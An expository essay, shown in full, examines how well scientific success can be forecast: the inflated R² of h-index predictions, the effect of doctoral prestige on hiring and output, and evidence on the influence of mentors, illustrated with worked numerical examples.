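Acuna, Allesina and Kording (2012), in *Predicting scientific success*, published a formula for forecasting a scientist's h-index, which combines the number of a person's papers with their citations. The formula is a weighted sum of the current h-index, the square root of the number of papers, the years since the first paper, the number of different journals published in, and the number of papers in leading journals. According to Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012), the data came from 3,293 scientists, nearly all neuroscientists. Kording presented the formula as a supplement to expert judgement for people 5 to 15 years after their first paper.

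The formula's five-year forecasts had an R² of 0.67, meaning they accounted for 67% of the variation between people. Later models scored higher. In *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016) reported an R² of 0.92, also for five-year forecasts.

These figures are much less impressive than they look. The h-index can never fall, so a person's index in five years' time includes everything they have already achieved. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, worked out how much this alone contributes. Suppose that everyone's h-index grows each year by a random amount with the same average and a variance of σ², regardless of what happened before. After *t* years the variance between people is *t*σ², and after another Δ*t* years it is (*t* + Δ*t*)σ². The two totals have the first *t* years in common, so their covariance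 is *t*σ². The correlation between them is therefore

*t*σ² / √(*t*σ² × (*t* + Δ*t*)σ²) = √(*t* / (*t* + Δ*t*))

and R², the square of the correlation, is *t* / (*t* + Δ*t*). For people five years into their careers, a forecast five years ahead has an R² of 5/10, or 0.50, although nobody in this imaginary world is any better than anybody else. For people ten years in, it is 10/15, or 0.67, the same as the published figure for Acuna's formula.

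Suppose each researcher's h-index rises by 0, 1 or 2 every year with equal probability, so the average rise is 1. After five years, one lucky researcher has an index of 8 and one unlucky researcher has an index of 2.

| | Lucky researcher | Unlucky researcher |
|---|---|---|
| h-index after year 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Expected gain in years 6 to 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected h-index after year 10 | 13 | 7 |

A forecast that the lucky researcher will still be ahead after year 10 will nearly always be right, and across many such researchers the R² is 0.50. But an employer who hires someone after year 5 benefits only from their later work. The two researchers are equal in that, and the R² for the gain after year 5 is zero.

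Penner and colleagues confirmed the problem with real data. They built artificial careers by drawing each year's rise in the h-index at random from the rises of real physicists. A simple forecast of the h-index in these careers had a higher R² than Acuna's model had in the real ones. In a second test they kept each physicist's yearly number of papers but assigned the papers at random, which removed differences in quality between people. The R² was again high. They compared this to a stock market index, whose level today predicts its level in three months well even though its past gains hardly predict its future gains.

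Mixing career stages inflates the figures further, because a model can do well by predicting that professors with long careers will still have a higher index than beginners. In a commentary, *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013), Penner and colleagues applied Acuna's model to 100 assistant professors of physics, two from each of 50 leading American departments. The model did reasonably well up to six years ahead when they pooled all career stages, but much worse when they looked separately at forecasts made one, two or three years after a physicist's first paper.

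They then tried to forecast only the increase in the h-index, using 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics. The model did much worse than it had on the total, and worst in the samples of younger scientists. Within each sample, however, career stage made less difference than the forecasts of the total suggest. Forecasts made after one year of publishing were poor, but from the third year on they didn't get steadily better with experience. Part of the apparent unpredictability of young researchers is therefore also an artefact, because the formula *t* / (*t* + Δ*t*) gives a lower R² to people with short careers even when everyone's future is equally random.

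### Forecasting new work

Even the increase in the h-index is partly due to old work, because papers go on collecting citations for years. In *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, Mazloumian (2012) accurately predicted future citations to papers a scientist had already published, but found citations to papers they had not yet written "hardly predictable". Similarly, Dong and colleagues' model scored 0.99 out of 1 at identifying which existing papers would count towards an author's future h-index, but 0.77 for new papers.

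Penner and colleagues were slightly more optimistic. They divided careers into years 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15, and counted only the papers and citations that fell within each period. Prominent physicists who did well in one period tended to do somewhat better in the next. The correlations were low, though slightly higher between the second and third periods than between the first and second. The number of papers, the number of citations and the h-index all predicted about equally well.

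They regard the results for prominent scientists as an upper limit on how predictable careers are, partly because the correlations were even smaller in the younger samples. This is doubtful because the prominent scientists were all very successful, and limiting a sample to such people usually lowers correlations. The correlations in the younger samples may have been smaller because those researchers had short records and were also selected, in the physicists' case by having jobs at leading departments.

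Kwiek and Szymula counted different papers at each stage, so the persistence they found is not an artefact of this kind. Their much stronger results probably have several causes. They included careers that lasted, whether successful or not, and mostly used ten-year periods, which even out good and bad years. They also measured how many papers researchers published, which depends less on luck than how often those papers were cited.

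Predicting something other than citations avoids the artefact altogether. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* tested how well the h-index ranks scientists by the awards they will have five years later. The rank correlation fell from 0.32 in 2004 to 0.24 in 2014. Leaving ties aside, 0.24 means that for two scientists picked at random, the one with the higher h-index will have the better record of awards about 62% of the time. A version of the index that divides credit among co-authors did better, and its correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.33 over the same period. Growing lists of authors are therefore a likely reason the ordinary h-index became less accurate.

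More recent work combines many kinds of data. *Career-long data outperforms recent data in predicting the publication success of physicists* describes machine-learning models that use authors' reputations and how quickly their papers gain citations. The finding in its title fits the earlier argument about reliability and suggests that a committee should be careful about judging a candidate only on the last few years.

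Better algorithms may not help much if the remaining variation is luck. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review whose topics range from weather to academic careers, distinguishes the accuracy of existing forecasts from the highest accuracy that any forecast could reach. More work on a model is worthwhile only if the gap between the two is large. If the Q-model is right about how much of a single paper's impact is luck, the limit is low for any forecast based only on the author. A model that also used the paper's subject and timing might do better, but nobody has this information about papers that a job candidate has yet to write.

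Studying only researchers who became prominent gives a misleadingly clear picture of how well early success predicts later success. *Early career factors largely determine future impact* (2023) examined the world's 100 most prominent researchers across eight fields. Over 95% of them had at least one of four advantages in their first five years: a post at a top-25 university, a paper in a top-five journal, most of their papers in high-impact journals, or a prominent co-author. But this figure means little without a comparison group. If half of ordinary researchers had each advantage, independently of the others, 94% of them would have at least one. The study also found that the prominent researchers who had a head start in citations were more likely to have all four advantages. That is more informative, but it still can't show how many people had all four and never became prominent.

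### Career breaks and people who leave

An early publication count depends on how much time a person had for research as well as on how good they are at it. If a researcher who writes two papers a year takes a year of parental leave, they write eight papers over five years instead of ten. Their count is 20% lower, although they were just as productive while at work. Over ten years, the difference is 10%. Because papers take time to appear, the gap may come a year or more after the leave, when the person is back at work and seems to be underperforming.

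An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the number of papers by the years a person actually worked. That works when someone stopped work completely for a time, but not when they worked reduced hours for several years or couldn't apply for a grant while on leave. Kwiek and Szymula made no correction. They counted every year since a researcher's first paper, including any leave, and had no data on parenthood or working hours. They suggest that illness and family problems may explain many of the falls in output.

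This could matter for differences between men and women. In Way and colleagues' study, equal shares of men and women followed the textbook path. Among those who did, women published 0.46 fewer papers a year than men at the start of their careers as professors, though the two groups had trained and found jobs at similarly ranked departments. Their output then rose at similar rates and peaked at similar times. The study did not establish the cause of the initial difference.

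Kwiek and Szymula found that the gap between men and women varied by discipline. Being a man raised the odds of being in the top tenth at mid-career by 3 to 7% in economics, mathematics and computer science, but by 86% in biology, 112% in immunology and 127% in neuroscience. Physics and engineering showed no statistically significant difference. These figures hold early-career standing constant, so they leave out any advantage men already had by then. By late career the differences had narrowed, to 47% in biology and 46% in neuroscience. Among the Polish full professors, Kwiek and Roszka found no significant effect of gender, but everyone in that sample had already been promoted to the highest rank.

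A difference in career length can also look like a difference in productivity. For example, if men and women both published two papers a year, but men stayed in research for twelve years on average and women for nine, men would average 24 papers over a career and women 18, a gap of 25%. In Kwiek and Szymula's sample, women made up 33% of the scientists who had been publishing for 25 years, but 13% of those who had been publishing for 50. This is partly because fewer women entered science in the 1970s, so the figures don't show how much earlier women leave.

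Kwiek and Szymula report that about a third of scientists stop publishing within five years of their first paper, and about half within ten. Their persistence figures cover only people who stayed in science for at least 25 years, so a forecast for a beginner must allow for the chance of leaving. For example, if a fifth of the strongest early publishers left before mid-career, the share of them who went on to be in the top tenth would fall from 52% to about 42%.

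The missing careers also make it hard to know how often slow starters improve. Some people with weak early records might have done well with more time, but they lost their jobs or moved to other work first. Others left by choice after a strong start. A scientist who joins a company that keeps its results private may do excellent research for decades, but in a publication database their career appears to have ended.

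## Does a prestigious doctorate predict better research?

New graduates have usually published too little to be judged on their publications alone, so people who hire researchers also look at where they trained. A doctorate from a prestigious university predicts whether someone gets an academic post far better than it predicts how much they publish once they have one. It might also predict how much recognition their work receives.

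### Getting an academic post

*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traced the training of 295,089 professors who worked at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. Among those with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of universities, and 13.8% had trained at five: Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering* (Lievers, Goggins and Arsenault, 2026) similarly found that 22% of institutions had trained 78% of the professors in that field.

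These shares don't show a graduate's chances of becoming a professor, because neither study counted the graduates who never became one. Suppose one university awards 500 doctorates a year and another awards 50, and 10% of the graduates of each become professors. The first supplies ten times as many professors, even though its graduates have the same chance of becoming one.

Whether people move up or down in prestige is more informative. Wapman and colleagues ranked a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hired its graduates. Depending on the field, only 5 to 23% of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one where they trained.

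If a few universities train most professors but employ only a small share of them, most of their graduates who become professors have to take jobs at lower-ranked universities. A ranking built from placements will also match those placements to some extent. To account for both effects, Wapman and colleagues randomly reshuffled the hires, keeping fixed how many professors each university supplied and employed, and re-ranked the universities each time. In 94 of 107 fields, the real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the reshuffled ones.

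The advantage continues after hiring. Professors with doctorates from universities that supply few professors were nearly twice as likely to leave academia in any given year as those with doctorates from the main suppliers. The data don't show why. Wapman and colleagues warn against using their results to guide hiring decisions, because individual outcomes vary so much.

### How a high bar magnifies small differences

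Gaps this wide could arise even if committees hired purely on merit. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue this in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection*, using signal detection theory, in which a decision-maker sets a threshold and accepts whatever exceeds it. If the threshold is very high, two groups that mostly overlap in merit can differ greatly in how many of their members clear it.

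The table compares graduates of two hypothetical departments as the hiring bar rises. Merit follows a bell curve of the same width in both departments, but the average is half a standard deviation higher in one.

| Hiring bar, in standard deviations above the weaker department's average | Stronger department: share who clear it | Weaker department: share who clear it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 50% | 1.4 |
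| 1 | 31% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.6 |

Every row covers the same graduates, and the two groups overlap heavily, but the share who clear the highest bar is more than four times as large for the stronger department.

Miuccio and colleagues illustrated the argument with 1,871 psychology students at 26 American universities. They scored each student by adding up the impact factors of the journals the student had published in (a journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent papers receive). Students at the top ten universities averaged 11.7 and the others 5.7, but the median student in both groups scored zero. A separate sample of departments graduated about 683 students and hired about 36 professors each year, so Miuccio and colleagues set the cutoff at 22.2, a score that 5% of all students would reach.

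They then assumed that scores follow an exponential distribution, so the share of a group scoring above a bar *c* is e^(−*c*/*m*), where *m* is the group's average score. That share is about 15% for the top ten universities, from e^(−22.2/11.7), and about 2% for the others, from e^(−22.2/5.7). A twofold difference in average scores therefore becomes a seven- or eightfold difference in hiring.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the assumed exponential distribution, which fits poorly when more than half of the students score zero. Without the students who had published nothing, the modelled hiring rates were 10.8% and 2.5%. When Miuccio and colleagues also dropped the exponential assumption, the rates were 8.2% and 3.3%, a ratio of about 2.5. The groups also differed more than their medians suggest, since one group's average was double the other's.

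The general argument holds despite these problems, but it shows only that wide gaps are compatible with fair hiring. Shott (2022), in *Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy*, objects that real committees don't hire on journal scores alone. In his field, archaeology, they also consider a candidate's research area and theoretical approach, and personal networks play a part. A student's journal score may also depend a good deal on their supervisor.

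### Forecasting where people start

Patterns across hundreds of thousands of professors may still be of little use for judging one candidate. In *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tried to predict which new computer science professors would start at one of the ten top-ranked American departments. They built their models on professors who started between 2010 and 2017 and tested them on those who started between 2018 and 2020. Across both periods, about 22% of these professors started in the top ten.

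The simplest rule was to predict a top-ten job for everyone with a top-ten doctorate. It identified 67% of the people who got such jobs, but it was right for only 36% of the top-ten graduates who became professors. The rest started somewhere less prestigious.

Dies and colleagues evaluated the more complex models by how well they ranked candidates. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.222 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

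| Information in the model | Best score |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.222 |
| Rank of doctoral department | 0.345 |
| Publication record | 0.406 |
| Both | 0.424 |
| Both, plus the network of co-authors | 0.458 |

The publication record predicted elite jobs somewhat better than the doctorate did. But that record included how often a candidate had written papers with professors at top departments, so it measured connections as well as output. Dies and colleagues suggest that the co-author network helps because it indicates who is likely to write a candidate's recommendation letters. When they widened the definition of an elite job to the top 20 departments or more, doctoral rank became the better predictor. Everyone in the data got a post, so the models can't predict who would fail to get one.

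### Output once in post

Professors at prestigious universities publish more, but they also tend to have trained at prestigious universities, so it isn't obvious whether the workplace or the training matters. Way, Morgan and colleagues separated the two in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019), using the same 2,453 computer scientists as in their earlier study of career paths. They treated the move from a doctorate to a first job as professor as a natural experiment, since people with similar training take jobs in different departments and people with different training take jobs in similar ones.

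Way and colleagues used a matched-pairs design, which compares people who are alike on measured traits but differ in the factor under study. In the first comparison, the members of each pair worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had trained somewhere more prestigious. In the second, they had similarly prestigious training and similar records before hiring, but one had got a job somewhere more prestigious. The researchers also matched people on age, gender, postdoctoral training and how much their subfield usually publishes. They left out the year of hiring, when many papers come from work done at the previous institution, and counted papers over the next five years.

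| Comparison | Average difference in papers over five years | Share of pairs in which that person published more |
|---|---|---|
| More prestigious training, similar workplace (359 pairs) | None detectable | 52.1% |
| More prestigious workplace, similar training (194 pairs) | 5.1 more | 57.4% |

The prestige of a professor's department predicted how much they published, but the prestige of their doctorate did not. Even department prestige predicts any one person's output only weakly. The professor at the more prestigious department published more in only 57.4% of pairs, so a minority of pairs with large differences probably accounts for much of the average difference.

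The result for doctorates is also easy to overinterpret, because everyone in the comparison had already been hired. A committee that values a famous doctorate will hire someone without one only if the rest of their application is stronger. If the doctorate predicted nothing and the rest of the application predicted output, people without famous doctorates should have published more than their colleagues after being hired. They published about the same amount, as we would expect if committees gave the doctorate roughly the weight it deserved. Way and colleagues didn't observe how committees decided, so this is only one possible reading. But their result is compatible with the doctorate being useful for sorting applications, even if it predicts little about people already hired.

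### The spread within top departments

*The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics* (Conley and Onder, 2014) avoids this problem by studying whole graduating classes of economics PhDs in North America from 1986 to 2000. It converts each person's publications into equivalents of a paper in the *American Economic Review* (AER), a leading journal, so a paper in a lesser journal counts as a fraction of an AER paper.

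The median graduate of the top ten economics departments had fewer than 0.03 AER-equivalent papers six years after graduating. At Harvard the median was 0.04, according to an earlier version of the study excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Academic economics is more winner-take-all than you might think* (2013). Niepelt's *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs* quotes Conley and Onder's estimate that only the top 10 to 20% of a typical class are likely to build a record that could earn tenure at a medium-level research university.

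Output fell so steeply with rank within each class that departments overlapped a great deal. The best graduate of Illinois or Toronto in a given year published about as much as the third-best graduate of Berkeley, Pennsylvania or Yale. Graduates were ranked by what they later published, so an employer can't find these ranks on a transcript. The ranks also depend on class size, since third out of 30 is the same relative position as first out of ten.

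Conley and Onder conclude that attending a top department is neither necessary nor sufficient for success as a research economist, and that a department's rank predicts success surprisingly poorly. Lower-ranked departments regularly produced stars, but less often than higher-ranked ones, as the table of hiring bars shows. An employer looking for the best few per cent of economists would find more of them at the top departments, but a typical graduate of those departments is not likely to be one of them.

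A department's research reputation may not be a good guide to how well it trains researchers. In an earlier paper, Conley and Crucini found that the research ranking of a department's professors often did not match the quality of its students' research.

Sundstrom (2014), in *Surprisingly high non-success?*, quotes Conley and Onder's judgement that even at the top five departments, it would be hard to call the bottom half of graduates successful in academic research. But low publication counts aren't always a sign of failure, because many economists go to central banks, government or business, where publishing in journals may not be part of the job.

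### Why a prestigious workplace might raise output

Way and colleagues considered four reasons why professors at prestigious departments publish more. These departments might hire people who were already productive, expect more of everyone, keep only the productive ones, or make research easier. They tested the first three on 555 professors who had not yet come up for tenure in 2011.

Higher-ranked departments selected only weakly for past output. For every ten places higher a department ranked, its new professors had published 0.28 more papers in the five years before starting. The top and bottom fifths of departments are about 160 places apart, so their recruits would differ by four or five papers. In the first five years after hiring, professors in the top fifth published 17 more papers than those in the bottom fifth. People publish less before they become professors, so a difference of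 four or five papers means more before hiring than after, but it is still well short of 17.

If departments' expectations drove output, new professors' output should move towards their department's median. Only 39.1% ended up closer to that median than to their own earlier output. However, a demanding department might push everyone to publish more without making their output more alike, and this test could miss that.

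Retention explained little either. By 2017, 71.9% of these professors were still at their first department, and departure rates were similar at all levels of prestige. Output was also a poor predictor of who stayed. Given one professor who had stayed and one who had left, guessing from their output would correctly identify who had stayed only about 62% of the time.

That left better working conditions as the main explanation. Way and colleagues reached this conclusion largely by elimination, but they also found that professors published more in larger departments and in departments with more doctoral students per professor. The additional papers were not necessarily cited more.

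The study's main weakness is that matching can only account for what the data contain. Committees read recommendation letters, hear candidates speak and judge their chances of winning grants. If committees can tell from this who will be productive, prestigious departments could be choosing better researchers in ways the matching missed. Way and colleagues reply that such qualities should also show up in people's earlier output, which they had matched. This only partly answers the concern, because early records are short and a well-informed letter may describe differences that don't appear in them. Some of the 5.1 additional papers could therefore be due to departments choosing better researchers.

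Archaeology shows a similar pattern. Shott took a random sample of 131 archaeologists at American universities and compared their early and later work using the h-index. For papers from around the time of the doctorate, the average was 3.1 both in departments that award PhDs and in those that stop at master's degrees. Over whole careers, the average was 13.1 in the PhD departments and 7.3 in the master's departments. Archaeologists in departments that award only bachelor's degrees had weaker early records, averaging 1.8, so hiring did sort people by early record to some extent.

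Shott attributes most of the later gap to cumulative advantage, but his study has the same limitation as Way and colleagues'. He also notes that the gap disappears after removing the most productive quarter from the PhD departments and the least productive members from the other departments. But removing the best people from one side and mostly the weakest from the other would shrink almost any difference.

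### More students and postdocs

In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) propose that prestigious departments have the advantage of more money to pay junior researchers. They studied 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines at 262 American universities. Professors in the most prestigious departments published roughly twice as much as those in the least prestigious.

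They counted a professor's paper as a group paper if it was written with students, postdocs or other junior colleagues at the same university, and as an individual paper otherwise. Professors published 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they usually publish with a research group, and 1.05 in the 13 where they don't. Their individual output was almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78, so the two sets of disciplines differed mainly in group papers.

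The contrast is less sharp for prestige. Zhang and colleagues ranked universities in each discipline and split the ranking into ten levels. Professors published 0.06 more group papers and 0.04 more individual papers a year with each step up, or about 0.54 and 0.36 more from the lowest level to the highest. Larger groups can't easily explain the 0.36 increase in individual papers, which is about half of an average professor's individual output. Zhang and colleagues call this increase modest and say they can't explain it.

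The evidence on funding is stronger. In disciplines with research groups, universities at the top prestige level had on average 4.2 times as many funded researchers per professor as those at the bottom level. Junior researchers published only slightly more at prestigious universities, by 0.0075 papers a year per level. Professors who had worked with the same number of junior co-authors over their careers had published about the same number of group papers, whether their university was in the more or the less prestigious half. However, Zhang and colleagues identified group members from the names on papers, so they didn't count students who never published, and their measure of group size therefore depends partly on output.

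They also followed 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Three to four years later, those who had moved to places with more funded researchers had, on average, 0.9 more group members than similar professors who had moved to places with fewer. This supports the first half of the explanation, that funding produces larger groups. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because the test measured group size, not papers. However, professors might move to richer departments because they already plan to expand their groups.

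Funding may matter less in computer science, the field that Way and colleagues studied. The top level in that field had about a tenth of the professors and only 13.2% of the funded researchers, compared with 31.6% of the funded researchers in biological sciences. If prestigious workplaces do raise computer scientists' output, the number of funded students and postdocs is probably not the only reason.

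### Recognition

Where people trained did make a difference to citations. Way and colleagues could compare citations for only 129 of their pairs with similar workplaces and different training. In these pairs, the person with the more prestigious doctorate received on average 301 more citations over the first five years as a professor, and had more citations in 63.9% of pairs. A more prestigious workplace brought 344 more citations on average, but the median advantage was only 112, so a few very large differences raised the average.

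These counts include new citations to papers from before the job, so graduates of prestigious departments might have been ahead because of work they did as students with help from well-known supervisors. Their papers might also have been better, or a famous name might have drawn attention to papers of the same quality.

Wapman and colleagues cite research showing that authors from prestigious institutions get papers accepted more easily when reviewers can see who wrote them. If readers behave like reviewers, some of the citations that follow a prestigious doctorate reflect the university's reputation. Someone who judges a candidate by both doctorate and citations would then be counting that reputation twice.

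### Do elite universities hire better researchers?

Evidence from salaries suggests that selection plays a larger role than Way and colleagues conclude. Elite universities pay more, which could be because they pay everyone generously or because they employ people who would earn more anywhere. *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?* (Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, 2026) concludes that they pay more because they hire the most valued professors.

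Garro-Marín and colleagues began with the AKM model, a standard method in labour economics. It follows people who change employers and splits their pay into a part that they take from job to job and a part that depends on the employer. The data came from a national survey of people with American doctorates in science, engineering and social science. According to a summary of the 2024 version in Education Research Report (2024), the employer's part varied so little that, taken literally, a professor would earn about the same at any university. The researchers found this implausible because it implied that Oakland University, a much less prestigious institution in Michigan, would match Stanford's salaries.

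In the 2026 version, Garro-Marín and colleagues report that professors who change universities are as likely to move to a less prestigious one as to a more prestigious one, and that their pay rises either way. By itself, this is weak evidence against the idea that elite universities pay everyone a premium. Such a premium would tend to reduce the pay of people who left for less prestigious places, but professors with secure jobs rarely move without a better offer. Garro-Marín and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because professors' work is highly visible and suitable jobs come up only occasionally.

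This conflicts less with the evidence on workplaces than it seems to. The salary data include people well into their careers, who may be valuable partly because earlier jobs gave them money and students, whereas Way and colleagues looked only at the first five years. An elite university could hire the most valued researchers and then make them more productive.

The studies also measure different things, and universities pay for more than the number of papers. Marginal Revolution's *What determines business school faculty pay?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study that valued a paper in a top-tier journal at $116,000 for a business school professor. A paper in a second-tier journal was worth a third as much, and papers elsewhere added nothing. Pay seemed to depend on the journals people published in rather than their department. By those figures, a professor with two papers in top journals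 would earn more than one with five second-tier papers, but would rank lower in a count of publications.

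## How much does a mentor matter?

Successful scientists tend to have successful students, but this doesn't show that they train students well, because good students and successful scientists choose each other. Suppose twenty students apply to two supervisors, neither of whom affects how students turn out. If the better-known supervisor takes the ten strongest applicants, those students will have better careers, and that supervisor will look like the better mentor.

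Assigning students to supervisors at random would solve the problem, but Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, rule this out because it might harm students' careers. The next best option would be a natural experiment in which students lost their supervisors for reasons unrelated to the students. Most of the large studies have neither, so they use academic genealogies (databases of who supervised whom) and try to compare students who could have been expected to do equally well.

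Students who have a mentor do only slightly better than those who don't. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* describes a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which the average correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19, equivalent to less than 4% of the variation in success. But nearly every research student has a supervisor, so for them the question is how much it matters who the supervisor is.

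### Supervisors with many students

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and measured their success by how many students they went on to supervise. That number depends partly on whether a mathematician's university awards doctorates, but it was strongly correlated with how many papers the mathematician published. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences had also supervised many more students than other mathematicians.

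Malmgren and colleagues then built artificial genealogies by randomly swapping students between supervisors. They swapped only students who had graduated in the same year, because opportunities to supervise changed greatly over the period. If it made no difference who supervised whom, the real genealogies should have resembled the artificial ones.

| Supervisor's total number of students | When the student graduated | Student's own number of students, compared with chance |
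|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | Any time | 37% more |
| 10 or more | First third of the supervisor's career | 29% more |
| 10 or more | Last third of the supervisor's career | 31% fewer |

If chance would give a mathematician ten students, one who trained early in a prolific supervisor's career would therefore have about thirteen, and one who trained late in that career about seven. Malmgren and colleagues suggest two explanations, both of which fit the data. Prolific supervisors may spend less time on each student as their careers go on, or ambitious students may seek out rising supervisors while less ambitious ones join famous supervisors later.

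The results are also hard to use when choosing a supervisor, because the groups are based on how many students each supervisor trained over a whole career, and that total is hard to predict for a young mathematician.

### Two mentors with different expertise

Many scientists have one supervisor for their doctorate and another as a postdoc. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied how the two combine. They used the Academic Family Tree, a website where users record who trained whom, and found 18,856 sets of a trainee, a doctoral supervisor and a postdoctoral supervisor. Most of the trainees were neuroscientists. Trainees counted as having continued in academia if they had later trained at least one person themselves, and 60% had not.

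To compare two people's work, they turned the abstracts of each person's papers into a list of numbers, based on how often different terms appeared, and measured how similar the lists were. They left out papers the two had written together, because those would have automatically made the lists more similar.

Trainees were more likely to continue in academia if their doctoral and postdoctoral supervisors worked on different topics and the trainees' own research resembled that of both. Liénard and colleagues call this intellectual synthesis. For example, a neuroscientist might learn to record from neurons during a doctorate, learn statistical modelling as a postdoc, and then build models of neural recordings.

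The evidence that trainees need to draw on both supervisors is weaker than the evidence that the supervisors should differ. Liénard and colleagues dropped similarity to the doctoral supervisor from their final model because it did not improve the predictions. They kept the difference between the two supervisors and the trainee's similarity to the postdoctoral supervisor. Someone who had simply moved into the postdoctoral supervisor's field would score well on both. The final model covers only 2,109 of the sets, because the others lacked data or were too recent.

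A supervisor's record of training people was a better predictor of whether a trainee continued than the subject matter was. The trainee's odds of continuing were 8.9% higher for each additional person the postdoctoral supervisor trained per decade, so five more people per decade would correspond to odds about 50% higher (1.089⁵ ≈ 1.53). The doctoral supervisor's record was a weaker predictor.

Liénard and colleagues tested whether this was because successful trainees had moved from a less successful supervisor to a more successful one, or into a thriving subfield. Neither kind of move predicted who continued. A simpler explanation, still possible, is that the most successful postdoctoral supervisors pick the best applicants, who would do better even if the supervisors taught them nothing. Postdoctoral applicants have already finished a doctorate, so their supervisors have more evidence about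 them than doctoral supervisors had.

Having supervisors with varied expertise can also be risky. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several doctoral supervisors did better than those with one. Scientists whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none.

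This seems to conflict with Liénard and colleagues' finding that having varied mentors reduces a researcher's risk of never training anyone. The samples may explain the difference. Everyone in their data had already got a postdoctoral position, so people whose unusual combination of ideas failed during the doctorate would be missing.

### Students of future prizewinners

Ma and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to separate mentoring from selection. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published over a million papers between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who had similar records up to the year of the prize. The matching used 11 traits: discipline, gender, year of first paper, number of papers, citations, h-index, average journal impact, number of students, number of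 co-authors, topics, and university rank.

The reasoning is that mentors with equal reputations should attract equally good students. The future prizewinners had a skill that had not yet won them a prize, so students could not have chosen them for the prize. If their students did better, the likely reason would be something the students learned from them.

The students of future prizewinners did better than the students of the other mentors. The table shows how many times as likely they were to reach each outcome. Ma and colleagues define a superstar as a prizewinner and academy member who is in the top quarter of their field for citations.

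| Outcome for the student | Raw data | After adjusting for other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a scientific prize | 5.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Election to the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Becoming a superstar | 5.4 times | 1.5 times |

The raw differences were about the same for students who graduated at least ten years before their mentor won the prize, when the win would have been very hard to foresee.

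Neither column gives the mentor's effect. The raw figures include differences between the students, and the adjusted figures may remove part of what the mentor did. Ma and colleagues adjusted for the student's own citations and number of co-authors, among other things. If good mentors teach students to write papers that others cite, comparing students with equal citations hides some of the benefit.

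Ma and colleagues offer several signs that the two groups of students were equally able. They got first jobs at similarly ranked universities and later supervised similar numbers of students, and a sample of them showed no significant difference in IQ. But for about ten years after graduating, the students of the other mentors published more and were cited more, averaging 37 citations a year compared with 28. The students of the future prizewinners then overtook them.

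Ma and colleagues argue that this makes the result more convincing, because early leads usually grow. It could also mean that the groups differed from the start. Students who prefer difficult, slow problems might choose mentors who share that preference, and both might win prizes for such work.

The main weakness of this design is that students may have been able to judge the future prizewinners' ability, even though the database didn't record it. A student can attend a professor's lectures, talk to people in the laboratory and ask which professors have the best ideas. Two professors with the same number of papers and citations can have very different reputations among people who know them.

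A mentor who has won a prize may also be well placed to nominate former students or mention their work to a committee, even if those students graduated long before. In the raw data, the students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize but only 1.8 times as likely to have high citation impact, so part of what they gained may have been recognition.

Knowing that a mentor will later win a prize also adds little to a forecast of the student's success. Ma and colleagues report that their models explain 34 to 44% of the variation in success, mostly through other variables, including the student's own citations. Adding the mentor's future prize raised that figure by about one percentage point for each outcome. Even a factor that doubles the odds of winning a prize can add little to predictions for most people, because most will never win one whoever trains them.

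### Big groups and small groups

Ma and colleagues found that students whose mentors had more students were less likely to succeed, other things being equal. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) examined this in more detail for 309,654 chemists, physicists and neuroscientists. It defined a student's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years before or after the student's graduation. It counted the largest quarter of groups for that year as big and the smallest quarter as small.

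Xing and colleagues counted students as having survived in academia if they trained at least one person within 25 years. In the 1990s, survival was 30 to 40% lower for students from big groups than for those from small ones. The results were similar when survival was defined as still publishing after ten years.

But among the survivors, people from big groups had more citations a year and trained more students. They were also more likely to be among the most-cited scientists, although this advantage has shrunk in chemistry and physics. The title of the 2025 journal version summarises the trade-off: mentees "thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups".

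Studying only the students who stay could produce some of this pattern without any difference in training. Suppose a big group and a small group each take in 100 students with the same spread of ability. Neither group teaches them anything, and the weakest leave first. If the small group keeps 60 and the big group keeps 40, the big group's remaining students will be more able on average.

| | Small group | Big group |
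|---|---|---|
| Students who start | 100 | 100 |
| Students who stay | Best 60 | Best 40 |
| Average ability of those who stay, as a percentile of starters | 70th | 80th |
| Future stars (the best 5 of the starters) | 5 | 5 |
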